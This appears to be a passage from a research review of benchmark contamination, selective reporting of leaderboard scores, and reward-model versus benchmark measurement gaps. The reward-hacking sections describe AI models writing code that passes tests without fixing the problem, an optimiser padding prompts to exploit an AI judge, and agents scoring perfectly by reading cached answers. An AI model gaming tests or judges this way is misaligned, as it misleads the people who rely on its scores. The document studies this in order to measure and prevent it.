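GSM1k's problems may differ from GSM8K's in ways that people don't notice and models do. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, therefore keep each problem and change only its wording. A language model rewrote every sampled GSM8K question twice, with new names and sentences but the same numbers, reasoning and answer. For each question they calculate

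D = score on the public wording − average score on the two rewrites

where a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average of D over the questions is the "public-form advantage". It measures how much a model benefits from the exact published wording, which is narrower than the total effect of having seen the question.

Rewording a question can also change its difficulty. Opoku and Banahene cite a 2026 analysis by Xiao and Cheng in which clean models scored about 21 points lower on reworded questions from the HellaSwag benchmark. As a negative control, Opoku and Banahene wrote 60 arithmetic and 40 science questions that had never been public, each in one original form and two rewrites. Exposure can't have affected scores on these questions, so any gap between the original and reworded versions must come from the rewording or from chance.

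The gap due to rewriting may still differ between the control questions and the benchmark. CleanScore allows for a difference of up to ρ, the "transport radius", which the researchers set at 2 points for their main results. If the public-form advantage lies between L and U, and the control gap lies between L′ and U′, the effect of exposure lies between

L − U′ − ρ and U − L′ + ρ

If the public-form advantage is between 2 and 8 points, the control gap is between −3 and 5 points, and ρ is 2 points, the effect of exposure could be anywhere from −5 to 13 points. That range includes zero, so an advantage that looks clear is no longer evidence of exposure.

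A placebo check tests the scoring code by treating each form of a control question as the original in turn, so the average advantage must be exactly zero. This check can catch a programming error, but it can't show that the rewrites are as easy as the published questions.

Opoku and Banahene audited five open models on 200 questions from GSM8K and 200 from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science benchmark. The ten estimated advantages ranged from −2.5 to +4.5 points, and none was clearly different from zero. However, their full rule for declaring a leak would have detected a 10-point advantage in only 5% of GSM8K audits and 11% of ARC audits, largely because the control sets are small.

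They then leaked questions on purpose to find out how much such an audit misses. They trained four small models on the public wording of 100 GSM8K questions, repeating the training four times for each model. Because training can also change a model's general ability, they measured the improvement on these questions relative to 100 others they had left out.

| Model | Gain on leaked wording | Gain on unseen rewrites | Visible to the audit |
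|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.3 | 15.4 | 8.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 12.5 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 46.0 | 36.1 | 9.9 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 18.0 | 21.3 | −3.3 |
| Average | 25.2 | 19.2 | 6.0 |

The leak raised scores by 25.2 points on the leaked wording and by 19.2 points on the rewrites. The audit subtracts the second gain from the first, so it misses 19.2 / 25.2, or 76%, of the inflation. This happens because a rewrite keeps the numbers and the answer, so much of what a model has memorised still helps.

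The 76% estimate has a 95% interval of 50% to 113%. At 100%, the rewrites gain as much as the leaked wording, so the audit detects no inflation. Above 100%, as with StableLM, the rewrites gain more, and the leak makes the public-form advantage negative. This range is too wide for us to use the 76% to correct an audit's result. A visible gap of 3 points would imply 6 points of inflation if half is hidden and 12.5 if 76% is hidden, and the implied inflation grows without limit as the hidden share approaches 100%.

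The hidden share may also differ for other models and other kinds of leak, because these models have fewer than 2 billion parameters and the researchers concentrated the leaked questions in a short final round of training. Some of OLMo's relative gain came from forgetting. In one run, its accuracy on the other questions fell by 34 points, while training on the leaked questions protected its accuracy on those.

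The same thing happened on ARC, where the audit rewrites the question but leaves the answer options unchanged. Training StableLM on leaked questions and answers raised its accuracy by 49 points on the public wording and 51 points on the rewrites. An identical training run without the leaked questions changed accuracy by 2 points or less, so the training procedure itself didn't cause the gain. Even with the options reworded too, the leak added about 20 points. Entirely new problems, such as those in GSM1k, should hide less of the inflation because a memorised answer no longer fits, but it is harder to match their difficulty to the original benchmark's.

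### How large is the inflation?

Deliberately training models on benchmark questions shows how much leaks can inflate scores. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, trained four reasoning models on a random half of the questions from six mathematics and science benchmarks. The models' average scores rose by 2.7 to 11.8 points, with a mean gain of 7.2. The largest rise was from 48.4% to 60.1%.

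These before-and-after comparisons include anything useful that the models learned from the worked solutions in the training data. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained one copy of a model on ordinary reasoning problems and another on those problems plus half of the benchmark questions. The second copy scored 8.8 points higher, which is a better estimate of what the leak added. A model whose training data contains a benchmark only once among trillions of words would probably gain much less.

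Finding out what a released model was trained on is harder. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tests base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. If the model wrote out another full test question that wasn't in the input, along with any answer options and the reference answer, they counted that question as leaked. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and 80.1% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% and 0.8%.

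They then marked every leaked question wrong and recalculated the average score on 20 benchmarks:

| Base model | Original average | Leaked questions marked wrong | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 | 16.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 | 5.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 | 1.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last when the questions it reproduced earn no credit. Reproducing them is strong evidence that it had seen them, but the drop doesn't measure how much this inflated its score, because it might have solved many of them anyway. On GSM8K, its score drops from 91.2% to 17.2%. It failed to reproduce 19.9% of the questions and solved about 86% of those, compared with 92% of the ones it reproduced. If the questions it didn't reproduce were equally hard and unseen, the leak would have added only about 5 points.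 But the method counts only exact reproductions, so those questions may well have leaked too, and the inflation would then be larger.

In contrast, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, found close agreement between results on public and private questions. GIM is a reasoning benchmark from Meta with 615 public questions and 205 private ones. They used an item response model to estimate the ability of 47 model configurations separately from each set, and the estimates correlated at about 0.97. The median difference was 0.13 on a scale where the models span about 3 units, and no model did consistently better on the public questions, as would be expected if they had leaked.

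All 820 GIM questions were private until after the tests, so this result shows how closely two well-matched sets agree when neither has leaked. It doesn't contradict the evidence of inflation on older benchmarks. Even without leaks, the two estimates differed by 0.45 or more for about one configuration in 20, so the effect of a small leak on a single model's score would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. A leak that raised every public estimate by the same amount would leave the correlation at 0.97, because adding a constant doesn't change a correlation.

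### Practice on similar tasks

Familiarity with a type of task can raise scores even if no test question has leaked. MaxxBench, a 2026 benchmark by Lo and Lo, tests for this by changing the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

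These drops of 13.3 and 15.8 points may come from practice on similar tasks, exposure to the original tasks, or the modified tasks being harder. There is more specific evidence that Kimi K3.1 Pro was exposed to another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0. On 9 of 63 tasks, it apparently stated rules from the hidden tests that it had never been given. Its predecessor did so on one task. An AI judge identified these cases, so the counts are approximate.

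*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) measured how training on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, affects benchmark scores. Versions of a model were trained on the same amount of data, with different shares of it from Arena. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a benchmark of similar requests, while the version trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%. Results on other tasks improved little.

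Whether this gain counts as inflation depends on the target. The model may have improved at the sort of requests that Arena users make, but if the target is general usefulness, a 26-point rise on one benchmark with little change elsewhere greatly overstates the improvement. New questions in the same style wouldn't reveal this overstatement, since practice would help with those too. A fairer comparison would give every model the same practice before the test, or use tasks with a different format.

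### Reporting the best of several results

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model and reports the highest score. If the errors in the scores are independent and normally distributed, the reported score will be too high by 1.54 standard errors on average. The bias grows slowly with the number of versions:

| Versions tested | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
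| Average bias in standard errors | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.25 |

For a model that gets 70% of 500 questions right, the standard error is about 2 points, so picking the best of ten versions would add about 3 points to the reported score. The bias is usually smaller when all the versions answer the same questions, because their errors are correlated. A correlation of r multiplies the bias by √(1 − r), so a correlation of 0.75 would halve it.

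This kind of selection was common on Chatbot Arena, according to Singh and colleagues. Users of the site submit a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. Singh and colleagues analysed data on 2 million of these comparisons and found that some companies tested many private versions and published only the one they chose. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4.

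To measure noise in the scores, the researchers submitted two identical copies of their own model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. In their simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper reports a gain of about 100 points from testing only ten.

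LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as new votes come in. It calls the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrary, notes that the identical copies' scores had overlapping confidence intervals, and says any developer may test several versions. The programmer Simon Willison objected that the site's first replies, on social media, had skipped the main point, that companies could publish only the best score from dozens of versions.

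The two sides' figures measure different things, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. The published intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points for the identical copies' scores, so chance alone would put them 12 points apart on average. LMArena's figure of 11 points is also reasonable for equally good versions. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, the standard error is about 6 points, and the highest score among 50 such versions would be about 14 points too high.

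Most of the simulated 50-point gain must come from real differences between versions. Picking the best of 20 versions gains 50 points only if their scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points. If noise alone has a standard deviation of 11 points, it accounts for about a sixth of the variance, and so for about 8 of the 50 points (the regressional effect described earlier). The other 42 points would be a real advantage with Arena voters.

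New votes correct only the part of the inflation that is due to noise. If a score that is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes gets another 2,000 unbiased votes, the bias falls to about 7 points. When a developer has tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena plans to label the model's score "provisional" until it has 2,000 new votes. But if the developer chose the version whose style Arena voters like best, more votes from the same people won't remove its lead, even if it is no more useful elsewhere.

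Singh and colleagues recommend publishing the scores of all tested versions and limiting each developer to, for example, three versions at a time. The highest score among three equally good versions would still be 0.85 standard errors too high on average, so readers would need to know how many versions a developer had tried.

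## Do the same measures of the gap work for rewards and for benchmarks?

Several measures of the gap work for both rewards and benchmarks, but usually only after a change in what they compare. A developer who tests 20 versions of a model and publishes the highest score uses a benchmark much as best-of-n uses a reward model, and in both cases picking the highest score selects partly for error. If the two problems are alike in other ways too, reward-model teams could borrow latent factor models from psychology, and benchmark teams could plot overoptimisation curves.

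### Two common accounts

Ulurmak and Kurban built their EvalSafetyGap framework on a review of 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety. The framework treats both benchmark scores and rewards as proxies, and its construct gap is the earlier benchmark gap, |B − C|. It also lists six things that may affect the gap in either setting: optimisation pressure, faults in the proxy, noise in the measurements, the amount of evaluation evidence, differences between training and use, and the model itself with its data and training process.

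The list doesn't give the size or direction of any effect, and more optimisation could even improve the target. Ulurmak and Kurban call the framework "an organizing hypothesis, not a formal unification", and they prove no equivalence between optimising a reward and competing on a benchmark. Their comparison of ten models can't test the hypothesis. It includes no training experiments, and 13 of its 70 basic values are estimates.

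The framework is more useful as a guide to what evidence a causal claim needs. Ulurmak and Kurban argue that a symptom such as saturation, or a link between that symptom and repeated selection, isn't enough. Researchers, they say, have to change the optimisation and measure both proxy and target. Reward-model researchers do this routinely, but most evidence on benchmarks comes from comparing existing models.

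*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Proxy Compression Hypothesis to explain why proxies fail. What people want from an answer depends on many features, such as truth, tone and safety. An evaluator compresses these into a score, so very different answers can score the same. For example, a valid proof and an invented one both pass a check of the final answer. Optimisation then favours whichever high-scoring answers are easiest to produce. If developers keep revising the policy and the evaluator in response to each other, the two may end up with the same blind spots.

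This account covers learned rewards, AI judges and automatic tests, and it counts benchmark gaming as one of the shortcuts that checking outcomes can't detect. But compression doesn't have to cause harm, because, as Wahi points out, a single number can preserve the correct order of answers for a particular task. The hypothesis also predicts that reward hacking gets worse as models become more capable, but the evidence is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy was no more prone to overoptimisation, and Zhao and colleagues found that stronger models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests.

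### Obstacles to a common measure

Learned rewards have an arbitrary zero point, which is one obstacle to using the same measures for both. Benchmark percentages have a fixed scale, but what a percentage point means depends on the choice of questions.

Also, a reward model usually compares answers to the same request, while a benchmark usually compares models. In the notation used for rewards, the mark for one benchmark answer corresponds to R-hat, and a model's overall score corresponds to J-hat, the average over its answers. A proxy can mark most answers correctly and still rank models incorrectly. Suppose model A answers 60% of questions correctly and model B answers 64%. The grader's only mistake is to pass 15% of A's wrong answers. A then scores 66% and B scores 64%, so the benchmark ranks A above B even though 97% of the marks across both models are right.

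A grader can also be poor at marking individual answers and still rank the models correctly, given enough questions. For example, if it gave the wrong mark at random 30% of the time, A would score 54.0% and B 55.6%.

Optimisation pressure is harder to compare. For a trained policy, the KL divergence from the base policy limits how much the gap can change. If the proxy's error always stays within a range of width M, Wahi shows that the signed gap changes by at most

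M√(KL/2)

A KL divergence of 0.02 therefore changes the gap by at most 0.1M. No similar bound is available for a leaderboard. Ulurmak and Kurban note that benchmark pressure can come from the choice of training data, repeated selection of checkpoints, fine-tuning on similar tasks and public competition, and they don't assume that one number could describe all of these.

Even for policies, a larger KL divergence doesn't imply a larger gap. In Wahi's example, three worthless answers are equally likely, but the proxy scores one of them 1 and the others 0, so the gap starts at 0.33. A policy that gives that answer less often has a KL divergence of 0.28 and a gap of 0.15. Another policy gives it slightly more often and has a KL divergence of only 0.013 but a gap of 0.40.

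Logged KL values may not be comparable between experiments either. In *Better Call Reward*, accuracy on 84 test questions had fallen from 50% to 33% by step 45 of training, when the logged KL was about 0.007. If that were the KL between whole answers, expected accuracy could have fallen by at most 6 points. Chance may explain some of the 17-point fall, but the logged value is probably an average per token rather than a total for the whole answer.

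The targets differ as well. People can say how much they like a particular answer, so it makes sense to give each answer a true reward. Benchmarks are meant to measure an ability, which extends to tasks that nobody has set yet, so a single answer can't be assigned a true amount of it. When two people prefer different answers, both preferences may belong in the target, and averaging them loses information, whereas if they disagree about the answer to an arithmetic problem, at least one of them is wrong.

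### Which measures transfer?

| Measure | What it needs | Does it transfer? | What must change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level gap | Proxy and target on one scale | Both ways, if such a scale exists | Convert learned rewards into predicted human ratings; define a benchmark's target as a success rate |
| Ranking accuracy | Pairs whose true order is known | Yes, to benchmarks | Compare pairs of models instead of answers |
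| Correlation | Target values for a sample of cases | Both ways | Use models as the cases and allow for related models |
| Reward distance | A reward for every possible answer or transition | To a benchmark's marking rule, but not to its table of scores | Compare the marks with correct marks, answer by answer |
| Regret | A set of options and their target values | Yes, to benchmarks | Make the options the models a buyer could choose |
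| Overoptimisation curve | A measure of pressure and repeated target measurements | Partly, to benchmarks | Replace KL divergence with something recorded, such as the number of versions tested |
| Latent-factor loading | Several measures of the same cases | To rewards, with caution | Treat reward models as the tests and answers as the cases |
| Matched-test difference | New items, equally hard, that nobody has optimised against | Yes, to rewards | Change the scorer as well as the items |

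Regret is the easiest measure to apply to both rewards and benchmarks because it depends only on the choice someone makes and what a better choice would have achieved. In the earlier example, where a benchmark ranks three models in reverse order, a buyer who picks the top scorer loses 6 points.

The theory behind regret transfers less fully. Skalse and colleagues' proof that nearly all imperfect rewards are hackable applies to the set of all policies. A buyer chooses from a short list of models, and an imperfect benchmark may never reverse the order of any two models on that list. STARC's bounds concern how a reward ranks policies in one environment, whereas a benchmark already gives each model a single score. On a table of such scores, EPIC only subtracts a constant, so its distance is just the correlation in another form.

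Ranking accuracy means the same thing for benchmarks as for reward models, but there is much less data to calculate it from. A reward-model test can include thousands of unrelated pairs of answers, while a benchmark with ten models has only 45 pairs of models. Each model appears in nine of those pairs, so one model's unusual score affects all nine.

Relying on a latent factor is risky for reward models because the common factor may be a shared bias. If several reward models had the same mix of target, length bias and noise as in the earlier example, each would load at 0.84 (√0.70) on the common factor but correlate at only 0.55 (√0.30) with the target.

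A matched test can miss a bias for a similar reason. New questions reveal whether a model memorised the old ones, but if the same reward model scores both sets, an answer style that exploits it works equally well on both. Wahi therefore distinguishes new inputs, which detect memorisation, from new evaluators, which detect answers that exploit the original scorer.

### Test suites as rewards and benchmarks

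Programming offers a direct comparison because the same kind of test suite can score a benchmark and supply a training reward. Rajan (2026) audited both uses in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*. For 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, AI models tried to write code changes that passed the tests without fixing the problem. Rajan then ran the changes that passed alongside the reference fix to check that they behaved differently. Claude Sonnet 4 found such a change for 22.4% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 57.8%, so the result depends on the model writing the changes as well as the tests.

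Ordinary training data contained far fewer wrong fixes. Rajan examined 873 solutions from the data used to train a coding agent. All had passed their tests but were worded differently from the reference fix. On an input that the task described, 19.4% of them behaved differently from the reference, but an AI reviewer judged only 6.9% to be wrong. The number of faults that a determined attacker can find is therefore a poor estimate of how often training rewards them.

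Benchmark tests that accept wrong solutions can distort both scores and rankings. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for about half of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected 19.8% of the solutions that had passed. The leading agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Stronger tests need checking too, since Rajan found that 61.9% of AI-written repair tests rejected the reference fix.

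In training, the effect depends on what the policy learns from the wrong solutions. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark. The experiment had two versions that differed only in whether the reward came from the original tests, about three per task, or from about a hundred extra tests per task. Zhang repeated each version five times.

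The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points. But on tasks held back from training, the model trained with the extra tests was only 0.20 points ahead (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). For two other small models, the difference also stayed within the 1.5-point margin that Zhang set in advance.

Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions from the untrained model to estimate how often each task's original tests accept wrong programs. These estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 with how often training later rewarded solutions that failed the extra tests. An audit designed for benchmarks therefore predicted where the reward would be wrong, but not how much ability the model would lose. For the main model, Zhang could confirm that only 47.6% of those rewarded solutions were wrong. The model had also produced such errors before training, and their share didn't grow during the 400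 training steps. A larger model or a longer run might learn to exploit the tests more.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports a similar result for larger software tasks. New tests that rejected a quarter of the solutions the old tests had wrongly accepted lowered the training reward, but performance on held-out tasks didn't detectably change. Changing the tests changes the training reward itself, so the reward can't be used to judge which tests are better.

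Tests that reject correct solutions also affect the two uses differently. On a benchmark, each one can lower a model's score. In training, methods such as GRPO compare each solution's reward with the average for the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task if such a test makes every attempt score zero. These tasks waste computing time but don't train the model toward wrong solutions. According to the same study, most tasks that the untrained model never solved had a test that rejects correct fixes, so a developer who selects "hard" tasks by their pass rate would mostly collect faulty ones.

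Better tests may still help in longer training. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) compared training on the same 4,889 tasks with the original tests and with strengthened ones. By step 250, the policy had mastered 40.9% of the tasks under the original tests but 29.0% under the stronger ones, because wrong fixes no longer earned full reward. Rajan reports that the stronger tests led to a training gain. However, the gain was measured on SWE-bench Verified, whose own tests accept some wrong solutions.

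Zhao and colleagues came close to an overoptimisation curve for visible tests by using search steps in place of KL divergence. After each step, they measured the gap between an agent's visible and hidden pass rates. Further search didn't remove the gap, and in several settings its 90th percentile increased. But a growing gap doesn't necessarily mean that the software got worse, since the visible pass rate may have risen faster than the hidden one. A full curve would need to show both pass rates at every step.

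### One score in training, selection and prompt revision

A developer can optimise the same score by training a model, selecting among its answers or rewriting its prompt. The average true and proxy rewards, J and J-hat, can be measured for all three methods, because each changes which answers users receive. Optimisation pressure is harder to compare across them. Wahi notes that limiting prompt edits doesn't limit KL divergence, since one added line can change most answers and a long addition may change hardly any.

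Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a prompt revision that exploited an AI judge in a contract-review system. The judge compared the agent's reasons for each decision with those of human reviewers. An automatic optimiser detected that the judge favoured certain terms and changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a preamble full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in finding defects didn't change. The compliance tests had only 9 to 19 cases each and Wahi reports single runs, so the size of the rise is uncertain.

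Comparing the change in the pass rate with the change in precision reveals the problem. Subtracting precision from the pass rate would make no sense, because they measure different things. New contracts scored by the same judge would not have revealed the problem, because the preamble can go into any explanation.

In another of Wahi's cases, a fresh test was enough to measure the inflation. Agents scored 100% on 47 contract cases when they could read cached answers, but 68.1% when they had no access to files. The 31.9-point difference measures the inflation well because the cases, agent and scoring were the same in both runs.

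Wahi's other paper compares the three methods in an invented example with five possible answers. Proxy A overrates two rare, poor answers, while proxy B overrates a worthless answer that the model already gives half the time. The table shows true reward, and two idealised methods represent training and prompt revision.

| Method | Under proxy A | Under proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.31 | 0.31 |
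| Exponential tilting (for training) | Rises to 0.67, then falls to 0.40 | Falls to 0.09 |
| Best-of-n, up to n = 4,096 | Rises to 0.68, then falls to 0.10 | Falls to 0.00 |
| Tilting in one limited direction (for prompts) | Reaches 0.60 | Falls to 0.04 |

Limited prompt changes look safe under proxy A because they can't concentrate fully on the rarest answer. Under proxy B, they end with a lower true reward than the stand-in for training, and only best-of-n ends lower. The covariance identity gives an early warning of this difference because the covariance between true and proxy reward under the base policy is 0.10 for A and −0.03 for B. No method is always the safest, so a developer has to test the particular combination of proxy and method.

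Benchmarks can directly serve as rewards. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) describes systems that rewrite their own code and keep the changes that raise a benchmark score. Prompt optimisers can do much the same with prompts. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) describes an experiment that tuned agents on some tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and then introduced new ones. GEPA, which rewrites prompts, produced strong gains on the original tasks but weak or negative transfer to the new ones.

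Benchmark pressure can also act through the choice of training data. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers selected training text to resemble a core set of common benchmarks. The resulting model scored highest on those benchmarks, at 66.5, but came third on a separate set of tasks, where it scored 44.2 and a model trained on a standard selection of text scored 46.3. The study combines an intervention with an outside measure, as Ulurmak and Kurban ask, though that measure is itself a set of benchmarks. It also compares too few ways of choosing data to trace a curve.

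### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have studied a similar problem for decades. Survival can take years to measure, so trials often use an earlier result in its place, called a surrogate endpoint. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways a surrogate can be related to the final outcome. At the individual level, patients with a better surrogate result also have a better final outcome. At the trial level, treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the final outcome more.

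| Surrogate in breast cancer | Final outcome | Link between patients | Link between treatment effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tumour found after treatment before surgery | Event-free survival | Hazard ratio 0.44 | R² = 0.03 |
| Disease-free survival | Overall survival | Correlation 0.90 | R² = 0.85 |

Patients with no remaining tumour had less than half the rate of relapse and other events seen in patients with remaining tumour. But across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on the share of patients with no remaining tumour explained almost none of its effect on event-free survival. In a different group of trials, disease-free survival passed both tests, the one comparing patients and the one comparing treatment effects.

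Buyse and colleagues give three reasons why a surrogate can pass only the individual-level test. Patients with milder disease may do better on both measures. A treatment may affect survival directly, for example through toxic side effects. And doctors may treat patients more aggressively after a poor surrogate result, which evens out the final outcomes.

Each has a counterpart in AI. Larger models tend to do better on both benchmarks and real work. Training that raises a score may separately make answers longer or less reliable. Developers who see a poor score may do more work on the model before releasing it.

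Here is an invented example in which a developer trains three models on tasks that resemble a benchmark:

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score, before and after | 40 → 52 | 60 → 65 | 80 → 89 |
| Expert rating, before and after | 4.0 → 4.1 | 6.0 → 6.4 | 8.0 → 7.9 |

After training, the scores and ratings still have a correlation of 0.96, because model size affects both. But the changes in scores and ratings over training have a correlation of −0.66. The benchmark is therefore useful for choosing which of these models to buy, but it is a poor way to judge whether the training helped.

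Most correlations between benchmarks and real work come from comparing existing models, so they correspond to the individual level. A reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is similar. Experiments that train policies on several reward models are closer to the trial level, because they measure what happens after an intervention. Medical guidance calls for both kinds of evidence, and *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* describes a widely used framework that ranks trial-level evidence as the most important.

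Validation can also go out of date. In advanced colorectal cancer, treatment effects on progression-free survival once explained 98% of the variation in treatment effects on overall survival. A later analysis of 22 trials found only 46%. Buyse and colleagues link the decline to the growing number of treatments available after the disease progresses. A benchmark validated on older models could similarly become less predictive when developers adopt new training methods.

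### An experiment to test transfer

To test whether a measure transfers, researchers would have to use the same proxies as both rewards and benchmarks. They could write 30 test suites, each with different faults, for one set of programming tasks. Before any optimisation, they would calculate ranking accuracy, correlation and the other measures for every suite.

For the reward half of the experiment, the researchers would train copies of one model on each suite and stop at several levels of KL divergence. For the benchmark half, separate development teams or automated agents would see only a suite's overall scores. They could choose data, checkpoints and prompts, and would submit their highest-scoring model. The researchers would record how many versions each team tried. Experts who didn't know which suite had been used would then judge all the models on new tasks.

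A measure would transfer between reward-model training and benchmark competition if its relationship with lost quality in one predicted the losses in the other. A correlation in both wouldn't be enough, because the same value could imply a small loss in training and a large one in benchmark competition. Ulurmak and Kurban would also have researchers specify in advance the target, the expected direction and the results that would count against the hypothesis.

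The sample size is the number of suites, not the number of tasks or answers. An observed correlation of 0.8 has a 95% interval of about 0.42 to 0.94 with 12 suites, and about 0.62 to 0.90 with 30. Medical simulations suggest that small validation studies can easily mislead. In *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics* (2026), a surrogate with a true trial-level association of 0.95 passed full validation in only 49% to 75% of simulations, while one with an association of 0.65 passed in about a quarter.

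No published study appears to have run this experiment. Rajan applied one audit to benchmarks and training data but trained no models. Zhang's experiment is the closest, because it measured the tests' faults before training and the model's ability afterwards. But it compared only two test suites, and used them only as rewards, not as benchmarks for competing developers. Repeating Zhang's five runs for each of 30 suites would take 150 training runs with a small model, and the benchmark half of the experiment would add to that work.
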